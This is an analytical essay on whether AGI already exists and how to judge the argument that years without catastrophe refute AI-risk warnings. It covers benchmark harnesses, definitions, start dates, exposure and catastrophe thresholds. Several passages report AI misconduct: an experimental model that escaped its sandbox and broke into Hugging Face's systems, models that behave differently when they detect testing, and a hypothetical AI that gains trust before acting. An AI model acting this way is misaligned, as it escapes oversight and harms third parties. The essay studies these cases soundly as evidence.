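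ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It is "not claiming" that Astra has this ability, because the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, and real life is messier. ARC Prize had already said when it released the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard in response to a machine's score. Chollet predicted at the time only that a rapid rise in scores would mean real progress towards AGI.

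### Two harnesses, 37 points apart

Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the "Provider Adapter", which uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. Under the standard harness, the model sees the game, chooses an action and may write notes for itself, but its private reasoning is not kept for the next move. The adapter keeps that reasoning and condenses it when the record gets too long.

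| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no extra reasoning beat its own best standard score by 34 points. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement.

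OpenAI had identified the cause about five weeks before Astra's launch. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that Sol could not see its earlier thinking, so it had to work out the game again at every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest messages, and Sol lost track of what it had done. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

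The test result depends on which combination counts as "the system". The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because they all get the same treatment. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to manage under those conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. But people who took the test remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A fairer human comparison for the standard harness would be someone who forgets their train of thought after every move and has only a notebook. Astra worked around this memory loss by inventing a dense shorthand for the positions of objects and its next steps.

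For the claim about years without catastrophe, the relevant system is the one people actually run, since only that one has had a chance to do harm. OpenAI retains reasoning in its own products, and TNW notes that any developer can use the same features, so the 99.9 per cent score applies to Astra as people use it. But if a harness can turn a model into an AGI, whether the model qualifies no longer depends only on its maker. Strands Agents, a project that develops such software, says that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. If that self-reported figure is right, Astra has no special claim to be the first AGI by this test.

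Some harnesses make comparisons with people unfair. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Human participants had no such help, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

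The pass mark may matter more than the harness. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. An average below 100 is unsurprising, because some people never finish a level and half of those who do use at least the median number of actions. If the pass mark is the average person's score, Astra probably passed even with the standard harness. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's estimate is for the public games and Astra's score is for the private ones. OpenAI also has an interest in a low human figure.

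### The other tests

The AGI Society compared Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed. Its table lists only "prior GPT evidence" for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, so the case for Astra on those two tests rests on what earlier models did. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. The AGI Society adds that Astra had not been tested directly on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

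The table below combines its findings of 10 September 2026 with the standards discussed earlier.

| Test | What a system has to do | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Converse like a person | From earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create what its designers cannot account for | From earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games efficiently | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
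| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do professional tasks in real software | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automate work that has several steps | 41.4% |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Impossible without a robot |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Score 100 per cent | No total on the definition's website |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Do at least eight | Judges rule after 2027 |

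Few of these rows contain a pass or a failure. There is no score on the office-work tests at which a system becomes AGI, and interpreting 59.3 per cent requires knowing what a competent professional would score on the same tasks. The Lovelace Test requires an output that the system's designers cannot explain. Engineers can seldom explain in detail why a large language model wrote one sentence rather than another, so nearly anything it produces might count.

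The AGI Society also mentions the Nilsson Employment Test, under which a machine must be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. The office benchmarks provide some evidence about this. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for Sol, and succeeded more often. But success on separate computer tasks falls far short of doing a whole job, for the reasons the Remote Labor Index showed.

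Broader comparisons also make Astra an odd threshold for AGI. At launch, it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's combined index, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its general ability would have to call those two models AGI too. Brockman's remark about "the previous model" is consistent with this, but Huang's announcement is not.

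### How a test can mislead

Keeping a test private stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on imitations of the test. ARC Prize publishes 25 of its games, which is enough to show a developer what the private ones are like. A judge can avoid this problem by inventing new tasks for each evaluation, but then no two systems face quite the same test.

Faulty benchmark questions can make a system look more or less capable than it is. SWE-bench asks models to fix real bugs in published software and uses automatic checks to test whether the fixes work. In 2024, OpenAI had programmers review part of it and discarded about two-thirds of the tasks they reviewed, because the instructions were too vague or the checks might reject good work. The cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of these that models often failed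 and found that at least 59.4 per cent had checks that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole set. If the checks on those tasks accepted only the original fix, a perfect programmer who wrote different fixes would score about 84 per cent. A model that had memorised the original fixes could score higher than that programmer, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

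Poor test conditions can hide an ability. Until late July, anyone could have cited Sol's official score of 7.8 per cent as proof that it was bad at learning from experience, but much of the failure came from the loss of its notes and reasoning. OpenAI's researchers say they had traced a low public score to a generic harness before. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the claim. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so their scores may not reflect what they do in ordinary use.

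Choosing the best of several results causes the opposite error. Suppose a model's true score is 50 and luck moves each run up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of six runs will average nearly 54. This hardly matters for ARC-AGI-3, because all six of Astra's adapter scores were above 96, but it matters more for close contests. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication, including Astra's rate of invented answers, which went from 4.2 per cent to 2 and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call the practice of re-running tests until the number improves "benchmaxxing". A less suspicious explanation is that test settings are often still changing in the last hours before a launch, and some of the changes favoured Anthropic.

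People also credit one system with what another did, but a company whose models can jointly do everything on a list may not have one model that can. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. As the AGI Society points out, OpenAI attributed the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra's part was to put the proof into a form that a computer can check, and mathematicians had yet to examine the result independently.

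Test errors affect strict and lenient standards differently. Suppose a standard requires a system to pass ten tests, and each test wrongly fails a qualifying system 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, a qualifying system will pass all ten only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). An existing AGI can therefore repeatedly fail to qualify under a strict standard.

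### Proving that one exists, or that none does

One well-tested system is enough to show that AGI exists, but showing that it doesn't would require examining every system with every reasonable harness, including systems that companies keep private. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was private, so even a thorough demonstration that Astra falls short would not have ruled out AGI in September 2026.

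People who claim that AGI has existed for years without catastrophe can choose which system to test. This makes their task easier in principle, but it also makes them more likely to find a system that passes by luck. Amar Ujala counted 44 major models in 2026. If each had a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is about 90 per cent. The true figure would be lower because real models resemble one another. Anyone who searches for a model that passes should therefore test it again on new questions.

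How hard it is to prove or disprove that a system is an AGI depends on whether an AGI must match people at everything or only at most things. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. If an AGI must match people at everything, one such failure shows that Astra is not an AGI, provided that the testers gave it a fair chance, but no finite list of successes can show that it is one. If an AGI only has to match people at most things, Walsh could produce a hundred examples without refuting the claim that Astra qualifies.

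Critics of Brockman's claim that Astra is AGI do not always distinguish between an unproven claim and a false one. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney does not believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against. The lack of a definition is a good reason to call Brockman's claim unproven, but it leaves the opposite claim equally unproven. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, was more exact when he wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

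### A cascade of evidence

Seven months before Astra, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that no decisive test was necessary. Their commentary in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), concluded that AI systems were already generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

Chen and colleagues informally define a general intelligence as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that we can still recognise clear cases. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their examples of humans, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which does not. We judge that other people have general intelligence by talking to them and watching them solve problems, not by looking inside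 their heads, and we grow more confident as the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines in the same way.

The evidence comes in three tiers, which Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises:

- Turing-test level means basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level means gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
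- Superhuman level means revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues argue that the leading language models have reached the first two. Almost no human reaches the third, so requiring it of machines sets a higher standard for them than for people.

Chen and colleagues also reject several other requirements. Language models do not set their own goals, but Chen and colleagues would call an oracle intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it set no goals and otherwise stayed silent. A capable body is not necessary either, since the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This last argument contradicts Chollet, who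 would consider the second master more intelligent if both had started with the same knowledge.

The comparison with people is the most appealing part of the argument but the easiest to challenge. A gold medal is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. GPT-5, for example, was excellent at mathematics but lacked long-term memory. Asking a machine to pass additional tests is therefore not necessarily prejudice.

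Daniel Story, a Daily Nous reader, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse anyone who includes bodily skills of being too focused on humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two meant the same thing.

### The reply that performance is not intelligence

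In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus reject the method itself because they think Chen and colleagues confuse statistical imitation of intelligent behaviour with intelligence. The paper is a longer version of their reply in Nature and sets out the evidence.

The same behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds then sorted pictures they had never seen before. Few would conclude that the pigeons had grasped the concept of a person as we do. A recent study compared how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources, and their ratings often matched. When the evidence was mixed, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident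 answers even when told in the input that the matter was uncertain.

The three also cite medical models that kept giving accurate answers when key information was missing but became unreliable after small changes to the questions. Their economic evidence includes the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add no more than 0.66 per cent to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. This is weak evidence about ability, because productivity also depends on how quickly companies adopt AI. The medical and news studies are better evidence, but they concern models that are old by late-2026 standards. Astra may well do better. Artificial Analysis found a large improvement in the hallucination rate on its knowledge benchmark, from 92 per cent for Sol to 51 per cent for Astra, though the lower rate is still a serious fault.

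The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the most radical version of the objection in the discussion at Daily Nous. He argues that a table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because 100 possible characters allow 10^2000 different texts of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because the example shows that something could in principle give good answers without being intelligent. He compares the tester to a shopper who normally recognises fruit by sight, but should stop relying on sight after learning that people are making convincing imitations.

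This is a good argument about the word "intelligence", but it has less bearing on catastrophe. A table that always gave the best answer to "How do I disable this power grid?", if one could exist, would be as dangerous as a genius who gave the same answer. The inner process matters to a safety record mainly because it affects what a system will do in situations that nobody has tested. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus are more convincing when they predict failures than when they deny that a system understands.

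### What they disagree about

Some of the dispute could end tomorrow if somebody ran the right experiment. The rest could survive complete agreement about what the models do.

| Point in dispute | Fact or standard? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do models fail after small changes to familiar tasks? | Fact | Altered tests, with people taking them too |
| Does their confidence match the evidence? | Fact | Comparing stated confidence with accuracy |
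| Did training include the test material? | Fact | Training records; new questions |
| Must an AGI set its own goals, have a body or learn quickly? | Standard | A decision about what the term is for |
| Must it reach its answers as people do? | Standard | The same |
| What did the founders of the field mean by AGI? | Fact about history | Their writings |

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their rhetoric suggests. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that a general intelligence would presumably do well on benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues accept that models make confident mistakes, though they say people do too. They still disagree about how often models fail outside familiar conditions and how that rate compares with people's. Both can be measured, and the results change with each new model.

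The historical question has an answer, but it does not settle which standard to use now. If the purpose is to test old warnings against experience, AGI should mean what the people who gave those warnings meant by it. Chen and colleagues count a system that answers only when asked as fully general. The warnings, however, were mostly about machines that pursue goals of their own, and Chen and colleagues concede that present language models do not form independent goals. Somebody who adopts their standard can defend the premise that AGI exists, but will find it harder to defend the premise that such a system would have caused a catastrophe by now.

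### Judging the definition first

Aguilera Briones would examine the standard for AGI before testing a system against it. He thinks better measurements will not end the disagreement over whether a system qualifies, because people using rival definitions are measuring different quantities. He compares "intelligent", which is partly a term of praise, to concepts in politics and art that competent speakers keep disputing because applying them involves a value judgement.

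His procedure, published in June 2026, first sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement, such as completed tasks, replaced labour or efficient learning. It then grades each definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. Finally, an audit establishes who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it and who may change the rules. He does not claim the procedure is neutral, because the criteria reflect his view of what a public decision needs. But every definition goes through the same steps, and anyone can object to a grade.

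The procedure helps explain Chen and colleagues' answer. They define general intelligence by task performance, and only definitions of that kind supported the claim he tested. The claim was that AI outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks, and he attributes some of its appeal to the wording. "Well-educated adult" sounds like a high standard, but a comparison on "many tasks" is much weaker than a full comparison with such a person. Chen and colleagues' phrase, "almost all cognitive tasks", is stronger, but they support it with a selection of impressive tasks and leave out some easy ones that models of the time failed.

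The audit would find that many of those involved have a stake in whether Astra is declared AGI, but very little authority to decide it. Brockman and Huang both benefit from a positive verdict, and neither adopted a definition that somebody else could apply. OpenAI's charter has one, but OpenAI wrote it, and no panel has had the job of certifying a claim under it since the agreement with Microsoft changed in April 2026. ARC Prize independently verified a result and published both scores. It also wrote the test and decides when to replace it, though it has less to gain than a developer from an announcement that AGI has arrived.

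Aguilera Briones has not shown that different people would reach the same grades with his procedure, and he says that independent users still need to try it. If it works, it can identify which definitions are clear enough to use and who stands to profit from them. But a regulator in Brussels and an investor in California could accept the same grades and still choose different definitions. He accepts this because he wants public institutions to be able to choose their own standard rather than adopt one from the companies.

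## When a system began to exist, and how to count its years

The second premise of the argument is that system S or its successors have existed for N years, with a real opportunity to do harm. Two people can agree that a system is AGI and still give different values for N, because they start counting on different days or disagree about whether a new version is the same system. Even if they agree on N, they may not learn much from it about what the system has had a chance to do.

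### Five possible start dates

A system's start date, from which its years are counted, could be the end of training, the first use inside the company, the first passed test, the public announcement or the start of wide deployment. GPT-6 Astra shows how well outsiders can determine these dates. Fried (2026) reported in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026. Its training data run up to 30 April, according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, so training cannot have ended before then. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that business users in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got the model on launch day and that a version for paying ChatGPT subscribers was to follow. A few days later, TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* described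 the model as steadily reaching subscribers.

| Start date | What is public about Astra | Time elapsed by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | Not before 30 April 2026 | About 7 months at most |
| First internal use | Some time before the launch | More than 3 months |
| First passed test | ARC Prize published scores at launch, but no agreed pass mark exists | About 3 months, if a score counts as a pass |
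| Public announcement | 3 September | 3 months |
| Wide deployment | Within days of the launch | Just under 3 months |

The dates can be much further apart. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023, but members of the public were already using it in February through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 but kept a waiting list for access until November 2021. Counting from open access would cut Sloan's six and a half years to about five.

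The end of training is the earliest of the five, but a finished model that nobody runs can't hurt anyone, and developers often train a model further after its release. The date of a passed test depends on when somebody wrote the test, and an older system may have had the ability for years without anyone checking. The developer chooses the announcement date for its own reasons. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) thinks AGI has become a marketing term. He quotes a report that Brockman, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

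For the second premise, the count has to begin with the first internal use, because a model can do damage before its release. ynet reports that during Astra's development, an experimental OpenAI model got out of its restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (OpenAI says the model was not Astra.) Counting only from public releases would leave that incident out. But the first internal use is the date outsiders are least likely to know.

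### The standard matters more than the day

Choosing among these five dates changes Astra's age by a few months, while using a different standard can change N by years, as the dated claims of arrival show.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their claim on the models of 2023, which they considered competent at nearly any information task that people can describe in words and score. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, suggested some current models are already a kind of AGI, since Anthropic's model Claude writes code about as well as the company's top engineers. According to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, Brockman chose Astra because one system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work. In the most recent claim, reported in El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX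 chief, on AI* (2026), Musk declared the arrival of superintelligence on 22 November.

| Who | What had arrived, and when | Reason offered | Time elapsed by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan | GPT-3, May 2020 | Beat specialised models at a wide range of language tasks | 6.5 years |
| *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don’t call it that)* | AI in general, 2022 | Average human results on exams and other tasks | About 4 years |
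| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | The leading models of 2023 | Competence at tasks nobody trained them for | About 3 years |
| Daniela Amodei | Claude, 2026 | Codes like a top engineer | Under 1 year |
| Chen and colleagues | The leading language models, February 2026 | Good conversation and expert-level problem solving | 10 months |
| Brockman | Astra, September 2026 | Hard science and office work in one system | 3 months |
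| Musk | Superintelligence, November 2026 | No specific evidence | 12 days |

Every row covers the same history of AI, but changing the standard moves N from six and a half years to three months, a factor of 26. Other standards give no years at all, because no system has met them yet. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He thinks present systems still lack continuous learning, dependable memory and consistent reasoning. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Marcus says that Astra meets only one or two of the ten points in his definition.

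*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot serve as a definition because people differ so much in ability, education and access to tools. If that is right, nobody can date the arrival of human-level AI as such, but it is still possible to date when a system first met a standard with a stated human baseline.

Some dates in the table are when an article was published, not when a system began to exist. Chen and colleagues published in February 2026, but their evidence was older. Johnson notes a March 2025 finding that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues' expert level requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported such a result in mathematics in July 2025. A system may therefore have met that standard by that summer, which would make N about 16 months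 instead of 10.

The case for the longest N is weak. Sloan defends his claim by imagining someone travelling back to 2020 and showing the researchers who wrote the GPT-3 paper a laptop connected to the models of 2026. He is sure they would call what they saw AGI. They might well, but they would be judging the models of 2026. The story gives no reason to think they would have said the same about GPT-3, which they had just built and tested. Sloan calls his own choice of 2020 extreme, and says we will never know exactly when AGI arrived.

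Another problem with the case for 2022 is that no single system did everything on the list. One program took the exam, others drew pictures, and another played the board game Diplomacy. The post's main hypothesis is that a large AI company could reach average human performance on any task if it invested enough, but a system that nobody has built cannot have a safety record. ChatGPT was the most general program of the time. A reader who tested it reported that it explained how to make a peanut butter sandwich but got 237 plus 465 wrong at every attempt.

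Critics made the same complaint about 2023. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, a reply written with the computer scientist Ernie Davis, accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of lowering the bar. The models of the time could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. Marcus and Davis also objected to the statement that the "most important parts" of AGI already existed, because nobody can know which parts are most important until someone has built the whole. This is a good objection to setting a date in advance, but it has less force against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's other prediction, that people will look back on these models as the first AGIs, just as they now regard ENIAC, a 1945 machine, as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable.

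Musk's claim would matter most for the warnings, because they mainly concern superintelligence, but it has the least support. An Anthropic researcher had just announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and Musk was replying to a joke about the hypothesis. He did not name a model. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

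### No clear moment of arrival

Even with a fixed standard, there may be no particular day on which AGI arrives. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared its arrival to driving into the San Francisco Bay Area. The scenery doesn't change at any one point, but a driver in the middle of San Francisco has certainly arrived. Planners define the Bay Area as nine counties, so it does have an official boundary. On the motorway from Sacramento, that boundary is in the fields just outside Davis, about 70 miles from San Francisco, where few drivers would say they had arrived. Similarly, anyone can check the date that an exact standard for AGI gives, but the best system on that date may hardly differ from the best one a month earlier.

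A test can also make a gradual change look sudden. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on problems with five-digit numbers. Small models get every problem wrong and large ones get most right, so the ability seems to appear at a certain size. But if the test includes shorter numbers and gives credit for partly correct answers, scores rise gradually with size. So the same series of models can have a definite start date on one test and none on another.

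*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2017) argues against waiting for everyone to agree that AGI is here. It cites a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. A fire alarm gets people out of a building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thinks the signs of AGI will always be open to dispute, as the smoke was.

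He was writing about signs that AGI is coming, and he made an exception for "an actual running AGI". That exception now looks doubtful. If Astra is AGI, then an AGI has been running since September at the latest, and experts still don't agree that AGI exists.

Nuclear fission had a much clearer threshold. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago knew that their pile of uranium and graphite first sustained a chain reaction on the afternoon of 2 December 1942, because they knew from theory what to measure. Most of the world did not learn that nuclear weapons existed until the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. So an exact start date can remain secret for years, and a company with a precise standard for AGI could likewise meet it without telling anyone.

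A range of dates is a reasonable alternative to a single day. For a given standard, the range runs from the last date on which every known system clearly fell short to the first date on which some system clearly passed. Brockman in effect gave a range, though without a standard, when he said the first AGI might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. The predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already in use in July. The successor, if it is GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. On that reading, N on 4 December was anywhere from 17 days to more than four months.

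Anyone using N to refute the warnings should take the lower end of the range, because the system may not yet have been AGI at the start of the longer period, and its safety record from that time may not count. A range of a few months hardly matters if N is six years, but it can be longer than N if N is three months.

### When a new model replaces the old one

Few models stay in service for long. OpenAI stopped offering the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so the system Sloan calls the first AGI was available for less than four years. The count reaches six and a half years only if it includes that system's successors.

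Suppose a company has offered an AGI for five years and has replaced the model every six months. AGI has then existed for five years, since some model met the standard at every moment, but no particular AGI has existed for longer than six months.

Which of these facts matters depends on the danger. If the fear is that any system at this level would soon do something terrible, all five years are relevant, and ten different models have had the chance to do it. If the fear is that a system would spend years gaining trust, money and access before it acts, no model has existed long enough to test this, though a plan could outlive a model if the replacement took over its notes and files. If the tenth model is far more capable than the others, the first four and a half years are weak evidence of what it might do.

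The Boeing 737 shows how a family record can mislead. Versions of the aircraft had been flying for about 50 years when airlines began using the 737 MAX in 2017. The MAX had new software that could push the nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of these aircraft crashed after the software reacted to faulty sensor readings, and 346 people died. The earlier versions' long record could not reveal a fault in software they didn't have.

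When a system changes, it seems best to restart the clock separately for each danger the change could affect. A lower price or a new name affects none of them. Retraining can change what a model can do and what it tends to do, so it should restart the clock for most dangers. Retirement stops the clock, because a model that exists only as a stored file can't do anything. The clock could resume if someone put the model back into service.

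A new harness is the hardest case. Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with another, although Business Standard points out that the model was the same. If the pass mark for AGI is between the two scores, the AGI began to exist when someone first ran the model with the better harness. For safety, the most important part of a harness may be the permissions it gives the model. A model that could only write text and can now spend money should be treated as a new system for judging financial harm, even if it is no more intelligent.

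### Copies, hours and permissions

A calendar year counts the same whether one researcher uses a system or a hundred million people do. A better measure is exposure, which is how much opportunity a system has had to cause harm. It depends on how many copies run and for how many hours, what tasks they do, and what permissions and access they have. Copies and hours are easy to combine:

> 1,000,000 copies × 1 week = 1,000,000 copy-weeks ≈ 19,000 copy-years

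A single copy would have had to start during the last ice age to run for that long.

When AI use grows quickly, most of the exposure in a long record is recent. If copy-hours double every year, the totals for six years are proportional to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the sixth year accounts for 32 out of 63, or just over half. If copy-hours grow tenfold each year, the sixth year accounts for 90 per cent. Dating AGI to 2020 instead of 2025 therefore adds five calendar years but perhaps not much exposure.

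Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so the million copies are not a million independent trials. If a particular instruction makes one copy dangerous, it will probably make the others dangerous too, and a week without a disaster may only mean that nobody happened to give that instruction. The resulting 19,000 copy-years are therefore weaker evidence of safety than 19,000 different people each working for a year without causing a disaster, because those people would have different weaknesses.

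Statisticians face a similar problem when they survey several members of the same household, whose answers tend to be alike. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

> n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of observations and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two of them. If ρ is 0, a million copies count as a million independent trials, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. Even a ρ of 0.01 removes nearly all of the apparent evidence, leaving the equivalent of about 100 independent trials. Nobody knows the right value for copies of an AI model, and it surely differs from one kind of failure to another.

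Copies can also act together. Blick reports that about 700 autonomous agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. It would be misleading to count them as 700 independent failures, or to count a million copies that caused no incident as a million independent successes.

Copy-years also count many copies running briefly the same as one copy running for a long time. A single copy that ran for many years would go through wars, financial crises and changes of owner, while a million copies that run for the same week are exposed only to that week's events. A fault that appears only in unusual circumstances, or only after a long wait, could easily go unnoticed in that week.

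What users are permitted to do can matter more than the number of copies or hours of use. Constantin reports that both versions of Astra block the most advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI has limited these to a small group of vetted users. Ordinary subscribers therefore add almost no exposure to what may be Astra's most dangerous ability, however many hours they use Astra. They do test the block, since some will try to get around it. But if no cyber disaster follows, that is evidence about Astra with its safeguards on, and it would not show that a stolen copy without them is safe.

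### Five years in a laboratory or one year in business

A system's exposure can differ greatly from its age. For example, one system might have spent five years in a locked laboratory, where ten copies answer researchers' questions with no connection to the outside world. Another system of equal ability might have been in use for only one year, but with a thousand copies that each run a small business, with a bank account and the authority to hire people.

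| | In the laboratory | In business |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 5 | 1 |
| Copies | 10 | 1,000 |
| Copy-years | 50 | 1,000 |
| Payments, at 20 a day for each business | None | About 7.3 million |
| People it deals with | Researchers | Customers, suppliers and staff |

The laboratory system's record is five times as long, but that system could do little except give bad answers. The business system satisfies the second premise far better because it has had millions of chances to cheat someone or move money where it shouldn't, and it could have hired people to do what it can't do itself.

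The laboratory record still has some value because researchers can read every answer, whereas a small fraud could easily go unnoticed when the system is used in a thousand businesses. Researchers can also offer the system a fake bank account to see what it does, although it may detect that the account is fake.

The laboratory system's exposure also depends on whether the lock works. In the July incident, according to Blick, OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity only days later, so its model had far more access than anyone had meant to give it. Running shops for a year gives the business system no access to a power grid or to a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, so its record provides almost no evidence about what it would do with either.

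## What counts as a catastrophe, and as its absence

The argument's third premise is that no event above threshold C occurred in the N years since AGI began to exist. The choice of C can make this premise true or false. Forecasters, philosophers and legislators have set catastrophe thresholds ranging from one death to the death of nearly everyone. Anyone checking the premise must also decide what share of the harm AI must have caused, and how long to wait before concluding that no catastrophe occurred.

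### From one death to nearly everyone

Two of the thresholds below come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. Hadshar reports their forecasts about AI and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe. California's wording is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and New York's original wording is from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The European terms are from the AI Act's list of definitions, the European Commission's *Article 3*.

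| Term | Key words | Least harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (tournament) | "human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" | Over 8 billion deaths |
| Existential catastrophe (Ord) | "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" | No number |
| Catastrophic risk (tournament) | ">10% of humans die within 5 years" | About 830 million deaths |
| Critical harm (New York, original act) | "death or serious injury of one hundred or more people", or damages of $1 billion or more | 100 people or $1 billion |
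| Catastrophic risk (California) | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident" | 51 people, or just over $1 billion |
| Systemic risk (EU) | "negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights" that can spread "at scale" | No number |
| Serious incident (EU) | "directly or indirectly leads to" harm such as "the death of a person" | One person |

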